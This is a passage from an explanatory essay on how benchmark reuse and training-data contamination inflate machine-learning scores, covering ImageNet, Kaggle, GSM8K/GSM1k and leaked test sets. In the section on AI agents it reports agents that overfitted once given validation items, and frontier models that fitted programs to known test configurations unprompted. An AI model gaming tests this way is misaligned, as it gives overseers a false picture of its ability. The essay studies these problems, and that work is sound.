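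The Ladder's guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 5,000 items and 500 submissions, the theorem's formula allows an error of about 20 points, twice the inflation that the boosting attack produces on an unprotected leaderboard. The advantage is that this limit grows slowly, reaching only about 24 points after a million submissions. The theorem is good evidence that the Ladder's approach is sound, but an organiser could not use it to put error bars on a real leaderboard.

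### Setting the margin automatically

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance. A margin of 1 point may suit the first week of a competition and hide all the progress in the last. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version without parameters, which compares each submission with the previous best item by item, much like the paired test described for SWE-bench Verified. The new submission must win by more than

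s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two submissions' results on each item. This is one standard error of the difference.

If two submissions differ in correctness on 400 of 5,000 items, s is about 0.28 and the margin is 0.4 points, or 20 items. If they differ on only 100, the margin drops to 10 items. An entrant who makes small, real improvements to one model can therefore still see them on the leaderboard.

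The threshold corresponds to a lenient significance level of about 15%. Blum and Hardt call the test heuristic because submissions that depend on earlier scores violate its assumptions and it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. But in their simulation, the attack inflated the score no more than luck alone would among that many random submissions, even after they adapted it to use only submissions that had raised the displayed score.

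They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions to the photo competition. The rankings barely changed, and in the top ten only a few entries moved, by one or two places. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the experiment suggests that the Ladder does no harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable, but it could not show that the Ladder would correct one distorted by overfitting.

Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* reports that it can overfit severely when the test set is small. The Ladder also tracks each entrant's best score separately, so an entrant with several accounts gets separate feedback through each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Baidu's excess submissions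 to the ImageNet test, covered in the next section, show that this is a practical concern.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a related defence in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, lets an analyst check many findings against the same held-out data. For each finding, it compares the results on the training and held-out sets, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two results are close, the analyst sees only the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the held-out result, also with noise added, and this uses one unit of a fixed budget. The algorithm stops returning results once the budget runs out.

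The noise gives the algorithm differential privacy, a property computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Replacing any one item in the held-out set barely changes the probability of any answer, so an analyst cannot detect a single item's influence and therefore cannot tailor a model to it. The protection is stronger with more items or more noise, and weaker with a larger budget.

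An honest analyst whose models do not overfit can therefore ask a great many questions and use almost none of the query budget, which shrinks only when the training result is misleading. But the method deliberately makes some answers slightly wrong, which competitors for a prize may find hard to accept.

### What happened in 120 competitions

The boosting attack shows what an entrant could do but gives little evidence of what entrants usually do. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used Kaggle's records to compare public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Entrants had received feedback only on the public items, so adaptive overfitting should make the public scores higher than the private ones.

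"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" examines the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy in most detail. In all but one, public and private scores rose together across the full range of submissions. If entrants had mainly been learning the public items, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept climbing. One competition, on recognising spoken words, received 24,263 submissions for only 3,171 public items. If a single attacker had made that many random submissions to a yes/no test of that size, then flipped the answers in those that scored below half and taken a majority vote, the result would have scored nearly 99% on the public items.

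Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so the researchers next looked at the top 10%. Of the four competitions with the most submissions, two showed almost no gap between public and private scores, and two showed gaps of about 1 point. In one of those two, private scores were higher than public ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

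Finally, they calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. In most of the four competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. The gaps for each team's first submission came closest to chance. Mild adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but the calculation treats submissions as independent, and many probably came from similar models. With large test sets, even a tiny gap counts as statistically significant. The researchers concluded that some overfitting may have occurred, but too little to change which submissions were among the best.

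Five of the 34 competitions had larger average gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues traced to flaws in the tests. One competition, on how robots detect surfaces, did not split its public and private items randomly. Another used brain recordings from only seven people, so its roughly 4,000 items contained far less information than 4,000 independent items would. The other three had very small test sets, including one with 90 public items and one with 100 private ones. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

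SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, far fewer than that. The private test set of ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, had only 100, and its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on it by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). They acknowledged the risk of overfitting. The reassuring results from Kaggle come mostly from much larger tests and may not apply to these two.

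Individual entrants do sometimes overfit. In a 2014 Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Chance can also reorder entries with close scores, but *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a sharp peak in the team's results on the public data that was missing from its results on the private data. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions, reports that entries sometimes overfit the public leaderboards, so it ranks the agents against the private ones.

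Kaggle may also appear to have less overfitting than AI leaderboards because its prizes depend on private scores. An entrant who overfits the public items mostly harms their own chances of winning, whereas on a benchmark with a single score, overfitting improves the entrant's rank.

### Why ordinary entrants do so little damage

Ordinary entrants train models rather than submitting random answers and combining them by score. These models resemble one another. If two models succeed and fail on nearly the same items, chance raises or lowers both scores by about the same amount, so testing the second adds little risk of a new error in the scores.

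Many tests also have more than two possible answers per question. Flipping works on yes/no questions because a wrong answer reveals the right one, but a wrong answer to a question with ten options still leaves nine. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews theoretical work that supports both explanations, along with work on "natural analysts", whose choices depend mostly on recent results or stay close to where they started.

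Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. An entrant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last is in effect following the Ladder voluntarily, because they ignore most of the information in the score, even though the organiser may show it to five decimal places.

Bertran and colleagues add that successful models tend to have short descriptions. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores and still end up with a familiar type of model, a standard training method and a handful of settings. Such combinations are few compared with the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible outcomes of the vote, so it is much less likely that one of them fits the test by accident.

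### Automated search by AI agents

These explanations depend on human habits that AI agents may not share. An agent can make hundreds of submissions without losing interest, and it can choose changes solely by their effect on the score.

Bertran and colleagues tested this by having agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. After each attempt, the agents could see their score on a validation set but not the items in it, and they made as many as several hundred attempts. Tests on separate data that the agents never saw showed no overfitting on any of the eight datasets. By comparison, the voting attack would add about 8 points with 300 submissions to a test of 5,000 yes/no items.

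The researchers then tested whether the successful strategies were short. They compressed each one into at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and gave this description and the training data to a fresh agent. The fresh agent matched the original result to within 5% at 38 of 41 stages. The original gains therefore probably didn't depend on peculiarities of the validation items, because such a short description could hardly have conveyed those peculiarities.

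In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each model beat the best so far, which is a version of the Ladder with one bit of feedback and no margin. On all eight datasets, they did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. A run limited to 50 submissions and seven improvements had only about 14 million possible histories by the seventh improvement. This small number gave guaranteed error limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, tight enough to be useful. The observed gaps were between 0 and 1.9 points.

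The same agents overfitted heavily when the researchers gave them the validation items and told them to maximise the validation score regardless of anything else. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Many of these agents had trained on the validation items, which *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) calls public score exploitation. The experiment is therefore more an example of training on the test than of learning from its scores. It still suggests that access and instructions matter more than the number of attempts, at least for validation sets of 5,000 items or more.

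*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem in a harsher setting. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the system chose among them using the same 2,000 or 10,000 items every time. Under the worst selection rule compared, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement on separate data. Some of these errors would have occurred even with fresh items in every round, because the system tested so often and picked the best of up to eight candidates each time.

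Their own method, REUSE, tells the proposing model only which change it accepted, if any. It then corrects for every history of decisions that could have occurred, because even a yes or no reveals some information. In their experiments it accepted no false improvements. The correction requires larger gains as a run goes on. For a change that alters the outcome on 5% of 10,000 items, their formula requires a true gain of about 0.8 points in the first round, but about 2.8 points in round 200 if the system has already accepted ten changes. Even so, REUSE's final classifiers were within 0.04 points of the best produced by any other rule. The false improvements accepted under other rules had therefore done little harm to the final result, though they would have misled anyone who measured progress by counting accepted changes.

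Apparent overfitting by agents may also be noise. Earlier researchers had found that agents' medal rate on MLE-bench would be 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they picked their final submission by test score instead of validation score. That gap overstates the overfitting, because picking by test score also benefits from luck on the test. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) attribute the apparent overfitting in earlier work to noisy evaluation, which can come from bugs that inflate scores and random data splits that favour weak solutions. Their agent never sees the labels of the items that guide its search, and its final submission is chosen using a separate set of items. With this setup, its average position on the Kaggle leaderboards kept improving, from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours of search to the 83.1st after 72 hours.

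Some recent evidence is more serious. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studied language models that search for better programs by trying candidates against a known set of test configurations. It reports that frontier models produced programs fitted to those configurations without being prompted to cheat. The task description revealed what the test would contain, so restricting the scores would not have been enough to prevent this.

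## Years of reuse of one test set: ImageNet and its replication

Image recognition researchers competed on ImageNet for most of a decade, far longer than the few months Kaggle entrants spend on a test. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds, and its organisers ran an annual contest on it. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning. After that, new ImageNet records were news well outside the field.

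### Baidu's extra submissions

The organisers kept the answers to the contest's test images secret. Teams uploaded their predictions to a server, which returned a score, and the rules allowed two submissions a week. On 19 May 2015 the organisers announced that one group had evaded the limit by creating multiple accounts. Two weeks later, ImageNet (2015) identified the group as a team from the Chinese search company Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, when the rules allowed about 48. It made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

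*Baidu Caught Cheating on Supercomputer Test* reports that Baidu led narrowly, with an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. According to the organisers, the extra submissions let Baidu's team pick, from many similar systems, the one that scored highest by chance, and choose its next research steps by their effect on the test score.

The first advantage can be estimated from the size of the test. With 100,000 images, the standard error of an error rate near 4.6% is about 0.07 points. Among 200 equally good systems with independent errors, the best would on average appear about 0.18 points better than it was, which is nearly the whole lead over Google. Baidu's submissions shared many errors, so the actual advantage was probably much smaller. The second advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on what the team did with the scores.

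The organisers said the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The team apologised and added a note to its paper. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu's inquiry found a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that the company dismissed Ren Wu, the scientist who had signed the apology.

### Rebuilding the test sets

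The submission limit applied only to the secret test images. Most researchers developed and tested their models on ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 images with published answers, which they could use as often as they liked. If reusing a test set makes its scores less reliable, the effect should have been visible there.

To look for overfitting from this reuse, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and researchers had probably tuned models on it even more than on ImageNet because it takes so little compute to use. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 pictures from the same larger collection as the original, and two graduate students labelled them. For ImageNet, the team collected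 photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them. The final ImageNet set had 10,000 images, ten per category.

They then tested 66 models on the new ImageNet images and more than 30 on the new CIFAR-10 images. The following models show the range:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Original rank | New rank |
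|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

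Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet loss to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the better models generally lost less. A straight line fits the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

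A model that was 1 point ahead of another on the original CIFAR-10 test was therefore about 1.7 points ahead on the new one.

### Why overfitted leaders should have lost more

Suppose an early model scores 70% on the original test. After years of tuning on the same images, a later model scores 80%, but 5 of those points come from peculiarities of the test. On new images of equal difficulty, the early model still scores 70% and the later one scores 75%, so the 10-point lead shrinks to 5. The slope of the line above would then be 0.5. Researchers had the most opportunity to fit the later models to the old test sets, yet both measured slopes are above 1.

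The slopes themselves are less impressive than they look, because a model close to 100% has few points to lose. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty and each system has a skill, s. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

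where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every system moves down the bell curve by the same distance. That costs few points near the top and many in the middle.

This model fits their published figures closely. On CIFAR-10, a shift of 0.45 standard deviations lowers the leader's accuracy from 98.4% to 95.5% and the random-features model's from 85.6% to 73.0%, almost exactly what they measured. On ImageNet, a shift of 0.34 predicts 72.9% for the leader and 43.0% for AlexNet. The leader scored 0.7 points lower than predicted and AlexNet 1.0 point higher. These differences are consistent with slight overfitting, but they are no larger than the margin of error of about 1 point on each new score.

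So harder images alone could explain the slopes. The evidence against adaptive overfitting is that the top models' accuracy fell about as much as harder images would make it fall, and little or no further. I think this is a weaker finding than "better models are more robust", but it is enough to rule out the idea that years of progress on these benchmarks were mostly an illusion.

The replication does not rule out every form of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated all the scores by roughly the same amount, which would not show in either the ranking or the slope. Detecting that would require a second set of images, split off at random when the benchmark was created and then kept unused for years. The researchers knew of no such set for either benchmark.

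### What made the new images harder

An 11-point drop on 10,000 images is too large to be due to chance. Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how people had chosen the images caused it. For ImageNet, at least ten workers saw each candidate image in a grid of 48 and ticked the images that showed the target category. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. This is close to 100% for a clear image of a throne and much lower for a cluttered or ambiguous one.

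The researchers assembled three versions of the new test set from the same pool of candidates. The results above come from the version that matched the selection frequencies of the original images, with an average of 73% compared with 71% for the originals. On that version, the models lost an average of 11.8 points. When the researchers required a selection frequency of at least 70%, the models lost 3.2 points. When they took the ten most-selected pictures in each category, the models gained 2.1 points. Average accuracy therefore varied by 14 points across the three sets, although all of them contained correctly labelled pictures from the same website.

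The matched version was much harder than the original, for reasons that remained unclear. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the difference to noise in the matching. They compare it to matching coins from two piles, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips each coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads every time and match the rigged coins' record, even though it is still fair.

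The winner's curse also affects pictures. An ambiguous picture that 60% of all workers would tick has about a 17% chance of getting at least eight ticks out of ten. Flickr supplies many such pictures, so a fair number enter the new test set seeming clearer than they are. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed one round of checking, so an original picture with eight ticks is more likely to be at least as clear as it seems.

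Engstrom and colleagues also describe the effect with a simplified formula. With n workers per picture, the new set behaves like a mixture in which a share

n / (n + α + β)

of the pictures resembles the original ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool, where α and β describe the spread of clarity in the pool. If both are 2, ten workers give a mixture that is 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered pool. Forty workers would raise the first share to 91%.

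To measure the real effect, they showed each picture to 40 new workers. The original images now averaged a selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which was meant to match the original, was less clear. In Recht and colleagues' own data, matching with five workers per picture instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause.

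Reweighting the new pictures by the 40-worker frequencies to correct for the difference reduces the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are still a little noisy, and a standard statistical correction for the remaining bias brings the gap to 4.6. A fuller model of the noise gives a final estimate of 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting or from other differences between the two sets of pictures, and the data cannot show how much each contributed. If the new pictures were otherwise no easier than the old ones, a decade of reuse added at most roughly 3.6 points to the average score. That is much less than the 26 points between AlexNet and the best model in the study, but much more than the 0.4 points between first and fourth place.

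### Similar models make similar errors

Reuse did far less damage here than the voting attack could have done. One likely reason, as with Kaggle's entrants, is that competing models resemble one another. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) counted how often any two of the 66 ImageNet models tested by Recht and colleagues agreed, meaning that both got an image right or both got it wrong. The models agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected for models of this accuracy if their errors were independent.

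Two models that are both truly 75% accurate and make independent errors would disagree on about 375 images in a test of 1,000. As in the paired test for SWE-bench Verified, their scores would typically differ by √375, or about 19 images (1.9 points). If the models agree on 85% of the images, they disagree on 150, and the typical difference falls to about 12 images. If the second model is a minor variation of the first and differs on only 25 images, the typical difference falls to 5.

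When someone tries a hundred minor variations of a model and keeps the best, the scores they choose among therefore differ very little by chance. The search can still find real improvements, because two models that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

Automated searches also produce similar models. Mania and colleagues ran a program that designs neural networks for CIFAR-10 and compared 20 randomly chosen designs. The designs were 96.8% accurate on average, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 97.5% of images. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 94%.

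It is less clear how much the similarity between models explains the lack of overfitting. For a test set of 50,000 images, the standard calculation guarantees that about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, will very probably all score within 1 percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Under a stronger assumption, which real models satisfy only roughly, it rises to 100 million.

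However, researchers choose each model based on earlier scores, so a guarantee must cover every possible feedback history, as with the voting attack. By the third model there are already 50,001², or about 2.5 billion, possible histories, far more than 100 million. Similarity slows overfitting, but it is only part of the explanation, along with others from the Kaggle section, such as researchers' habit of ignoring everything except clear improvements. Mania and colleagues also expect the full answer to combine several of these.

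### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote both the Ladder paper and the study of similar models, concludes from this history that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but that model rankings largely do. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. He makes this argument in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

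His strongest example is a dataset designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. *ImageNot* (2024) reports that the main model designs of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on its noisy web images, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Each design also improved on earlier ones by about as much as it had on ImageNet. Overfitting to ImageNet's particular pictures could hardly have produced that result.

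The evidence that rankings carry over to new test data is much better for large differences in accuracy than for small ones. AlexNet and ResNet-152 kept their places on the new ImageNet test, but the model that had been first fell to third and the one that had been fourth rose to first. Rankings that hold up across gaps of several points are little evidence that a lead of 0.2 points, like Baidu's, would also hold up.

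Hardt does not extend his confidence to language models. In the ImageNet era, researchers normally trained competing models on the same data, so a higher score pointed to a better design. Each language model developer trains on its own huge collection of text, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. A weaker model may rank higher because its training data happened to include more material resembling the test.

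A developer who expects multiple-choice exams might train a model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this kind of preparation training on the test task. They do not consider it malpractice, but it distorts comparisons between models. It differs from contamination because the test items need not appear in the training data.

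Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) note in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that existing benchmarks often rank language models in contradictory orders, even when the benchmarks are meant to measure similar skills. As a remedy, they recommend briefly training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, which makes the rankings agree better.

This answers a researcher's question about which model has more potential. A company that wants to use a model as sold may care more about how well it already does the task. Also, outsiders can retrain a commercial model only if its developer lets them.

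Hardt sees another problem with benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding weak models can change the order of the leaders. For instance, this can happen when a benchmark adds up each model's rank on every task and the added models finish between two leaders on some tasks but below both on the others. ImageNet did not have this problem because it had one task and one score. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summarised his current view of AI benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

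## Training on the test: GSM8K and its fresh copy GSM1k

Image researchers reused ImageNet's test pictures for years but did not normally train their models on them. Language models may have been trained on the test questions, because much of their training text comes from the public internet, where most benchmarks are also posted, often with the answers.

### How test items get into training data

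Much contamination is probably accidental. People copy benchmark questions into papers, blog posts and forum threads, and the programs that collect training text pick up the copies. Solutions to SWE-bench tasks can end up in training data in a similar way, because the software projects the tasks come from publish their fixes.

Developers usually filter their training data, often by deleting any text that shares a long enough run of words with a test item, but this misses rewordings. One problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. A version about a baker with 16 loaves would share few phrases with the original but have the same steps and answer. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), paraphrased test items can get past filters of this kind, and test material can also reach a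 model through other datasets derived from the benchmark. Synthetic data adds another risk, because a model that has memorised test questions may reproduce them when a developer asks it to write practice problems for a new model.

More thorough checks are possible when the training set is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, including GSM8K problems, for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That makes about 5 million pairs. The same check on the trillions of words in a large model's general training data would take far more computation.

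A developer could also train on a test deliberately. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from an accident, because the leading commercial developers keep their training data secret.

### Writing GSM1k

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. It contains about 8,500 problems, 1,319 of them in the test set, and by mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%. To find out how much of this was due to memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a new test set, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 in total to write and check new problems in the same style as GSM8K. The resulting set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. The writers were not allowed to use language models, which might have reproduced problems from their training data.

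Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of arithmetic steps and wrote a new problem with that number of steps. The team requested each number of steps as often as it occurred in GSM8K. A reviewer then checked each problem, and another person solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, the team discarded the problem. This step and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. Language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team removed another 170 problems to make the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8K.

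The ImageNet replication had shown how easily a new test set can turn out harder than the original, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether GSM1k differed in difficulty from GSM8K. They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for spotting the odd one out. The participants succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

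The researchers also tested two older models whose training data predated GSM8K, and these did about equally well on both sets. The result for one of them, GPT-2, is weak evidence because even its largest version solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, which left little room for a difference to appear.

### The gaps

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models in 2024, all with the same standard prompt. The following results show the range:

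| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 |

Some of this is noise. The two sets contain different problems, so results can't be compared task by task, and the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points for a model that scores around 80%, so a 2-point gap means little. The 8-point gap is about four standard errors, which is too large to be luck, although as the largest of 63 gaps it probably slightly overstates the true one. Gemini 1.5 Flash's negative gap can't come from contamination, so chance or slightly easier problems can evidently move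 a result by almost 4 points.

A gap that recurs across related models is more convincing than a gap in a single model. Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. The researchers also tested lesser-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Many of these did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which the researchers regard as evidence of Goodhart's law.

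Even the models with large gaps could do mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. The leading commercial models of the time showed almost no gap.

### What a gap proves

A model that has trained on a text usually finds that text more probable than it otherwise would. Zhang and colleagues used this to look for memorisation. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, given what came before. They added up the logarithms of these probabilities over each GSM8K test problem and divided by the number of characters:

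(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier text)

where c is the number of characters and xᵢ is the next piece of the text. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps. An extra point of gap went with an increase of about 0.012 per character, which makes a 200-character problem about 11 times as probable. However, the rank correlation was only 0.36 (p = 0.03), so memorisation explains a modest part of the differences between models. (The abstract labels the same figure r², which would mean a much stronger link.)

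Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models are exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test problems fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, a second model that scored its reasoning step by step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the right solutions leaked through those scores. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their developers found a few GSM8K problems in the published training data.

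A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K doesn't prove that a model was trained on the test questions. The developer may have collected training problems that closely resemble GSM8K, or trained many versions and kept the one with the best GSM8K score. Models can also depend on superficial features of a question. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

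The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the training data was clean either. Suppose a model can solve a share a of new problems and has memorised a share m of the test, regardless of difficulty. Memory only helps with problems it would otherwise get wrong, so

gap = m × (1 − a)

For Yi-6B-Chat, which solved 35.7% of GSM1k, a gap of 8 points corresponds to memorising about 12% of GSM8K. If GPT-4o had memorised the same share, its gap would have been 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of 1.0 and therefore too small to detect with GSM1k.

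Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the small gaps of the strongest models. Their developers may have been more careful with training data, or the models may have been skilled enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards skill because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

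GSM1k was useful only while it stayed out of training data, so the researchers kept it private. They promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models scored 95% on it. A later section covers secret tests as a remedy.

### Practising the type of task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much of the progress on GSM8K and MMLU (a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) came from training on similar questions. They tested 56 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants.

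The researchers divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to their general training data. They then fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in training, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead when computation is equal. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

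To remove the effect of practice, the researchers gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved greatly, including some that had scored no better than guessing, while the newer ones gained comparatively little. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

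An experiment on the older models alone supports the explanation. The researchers gave copies of these models the additional training, and the copies then outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When copies and originals both received further training on the same material, the lead disappeared.

They also had evidence that memorised questions were not the main cause. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no visible advantage in the usual format, which does not ask for the letter of an answer. When the researchers put the same questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models scored higher than the older ones, so their advantage probably came from handling that format better.

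A fresh copy such as GSM1k would not detect training on school mathematics, because that training raises scores on new problems as well as old ones. It is debatable whether the extra points are inflated, since the model does solve more school problems.

To equalise practice, someone has to train every model before testing it, with enough material to bring them all level, and for many tasks no such material exists. If a developer has trained a model on private data, outsiders may not be able to give other models equivalent practice.

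### Base models that recite the test

These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) gives much more direct evidence of contamination. It reports that some recent base models write out test questions that were not in their prompts.

Testers usually give a base model a few solved examples followed by a question, and the testing software normally stops the model once it has answered. Qin and colleagues removed the stopping rule, let the models keep writing, and compared the output with the rest of the test set. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but did not count paraphrases. For HumanEval programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's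 own solution; a different working program did not count.

One experiment covered four models and 20 benchmarks. After answering one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in the order of the test set, including the original's misspelling of "example". On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote were complete matches. This is hard to explain unless the test sets were in the training data, though the experiment doesn't show whether they got there by accident.

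The following table gives the share of each test set that leaked, in percent:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
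| MBPP (short programs) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |

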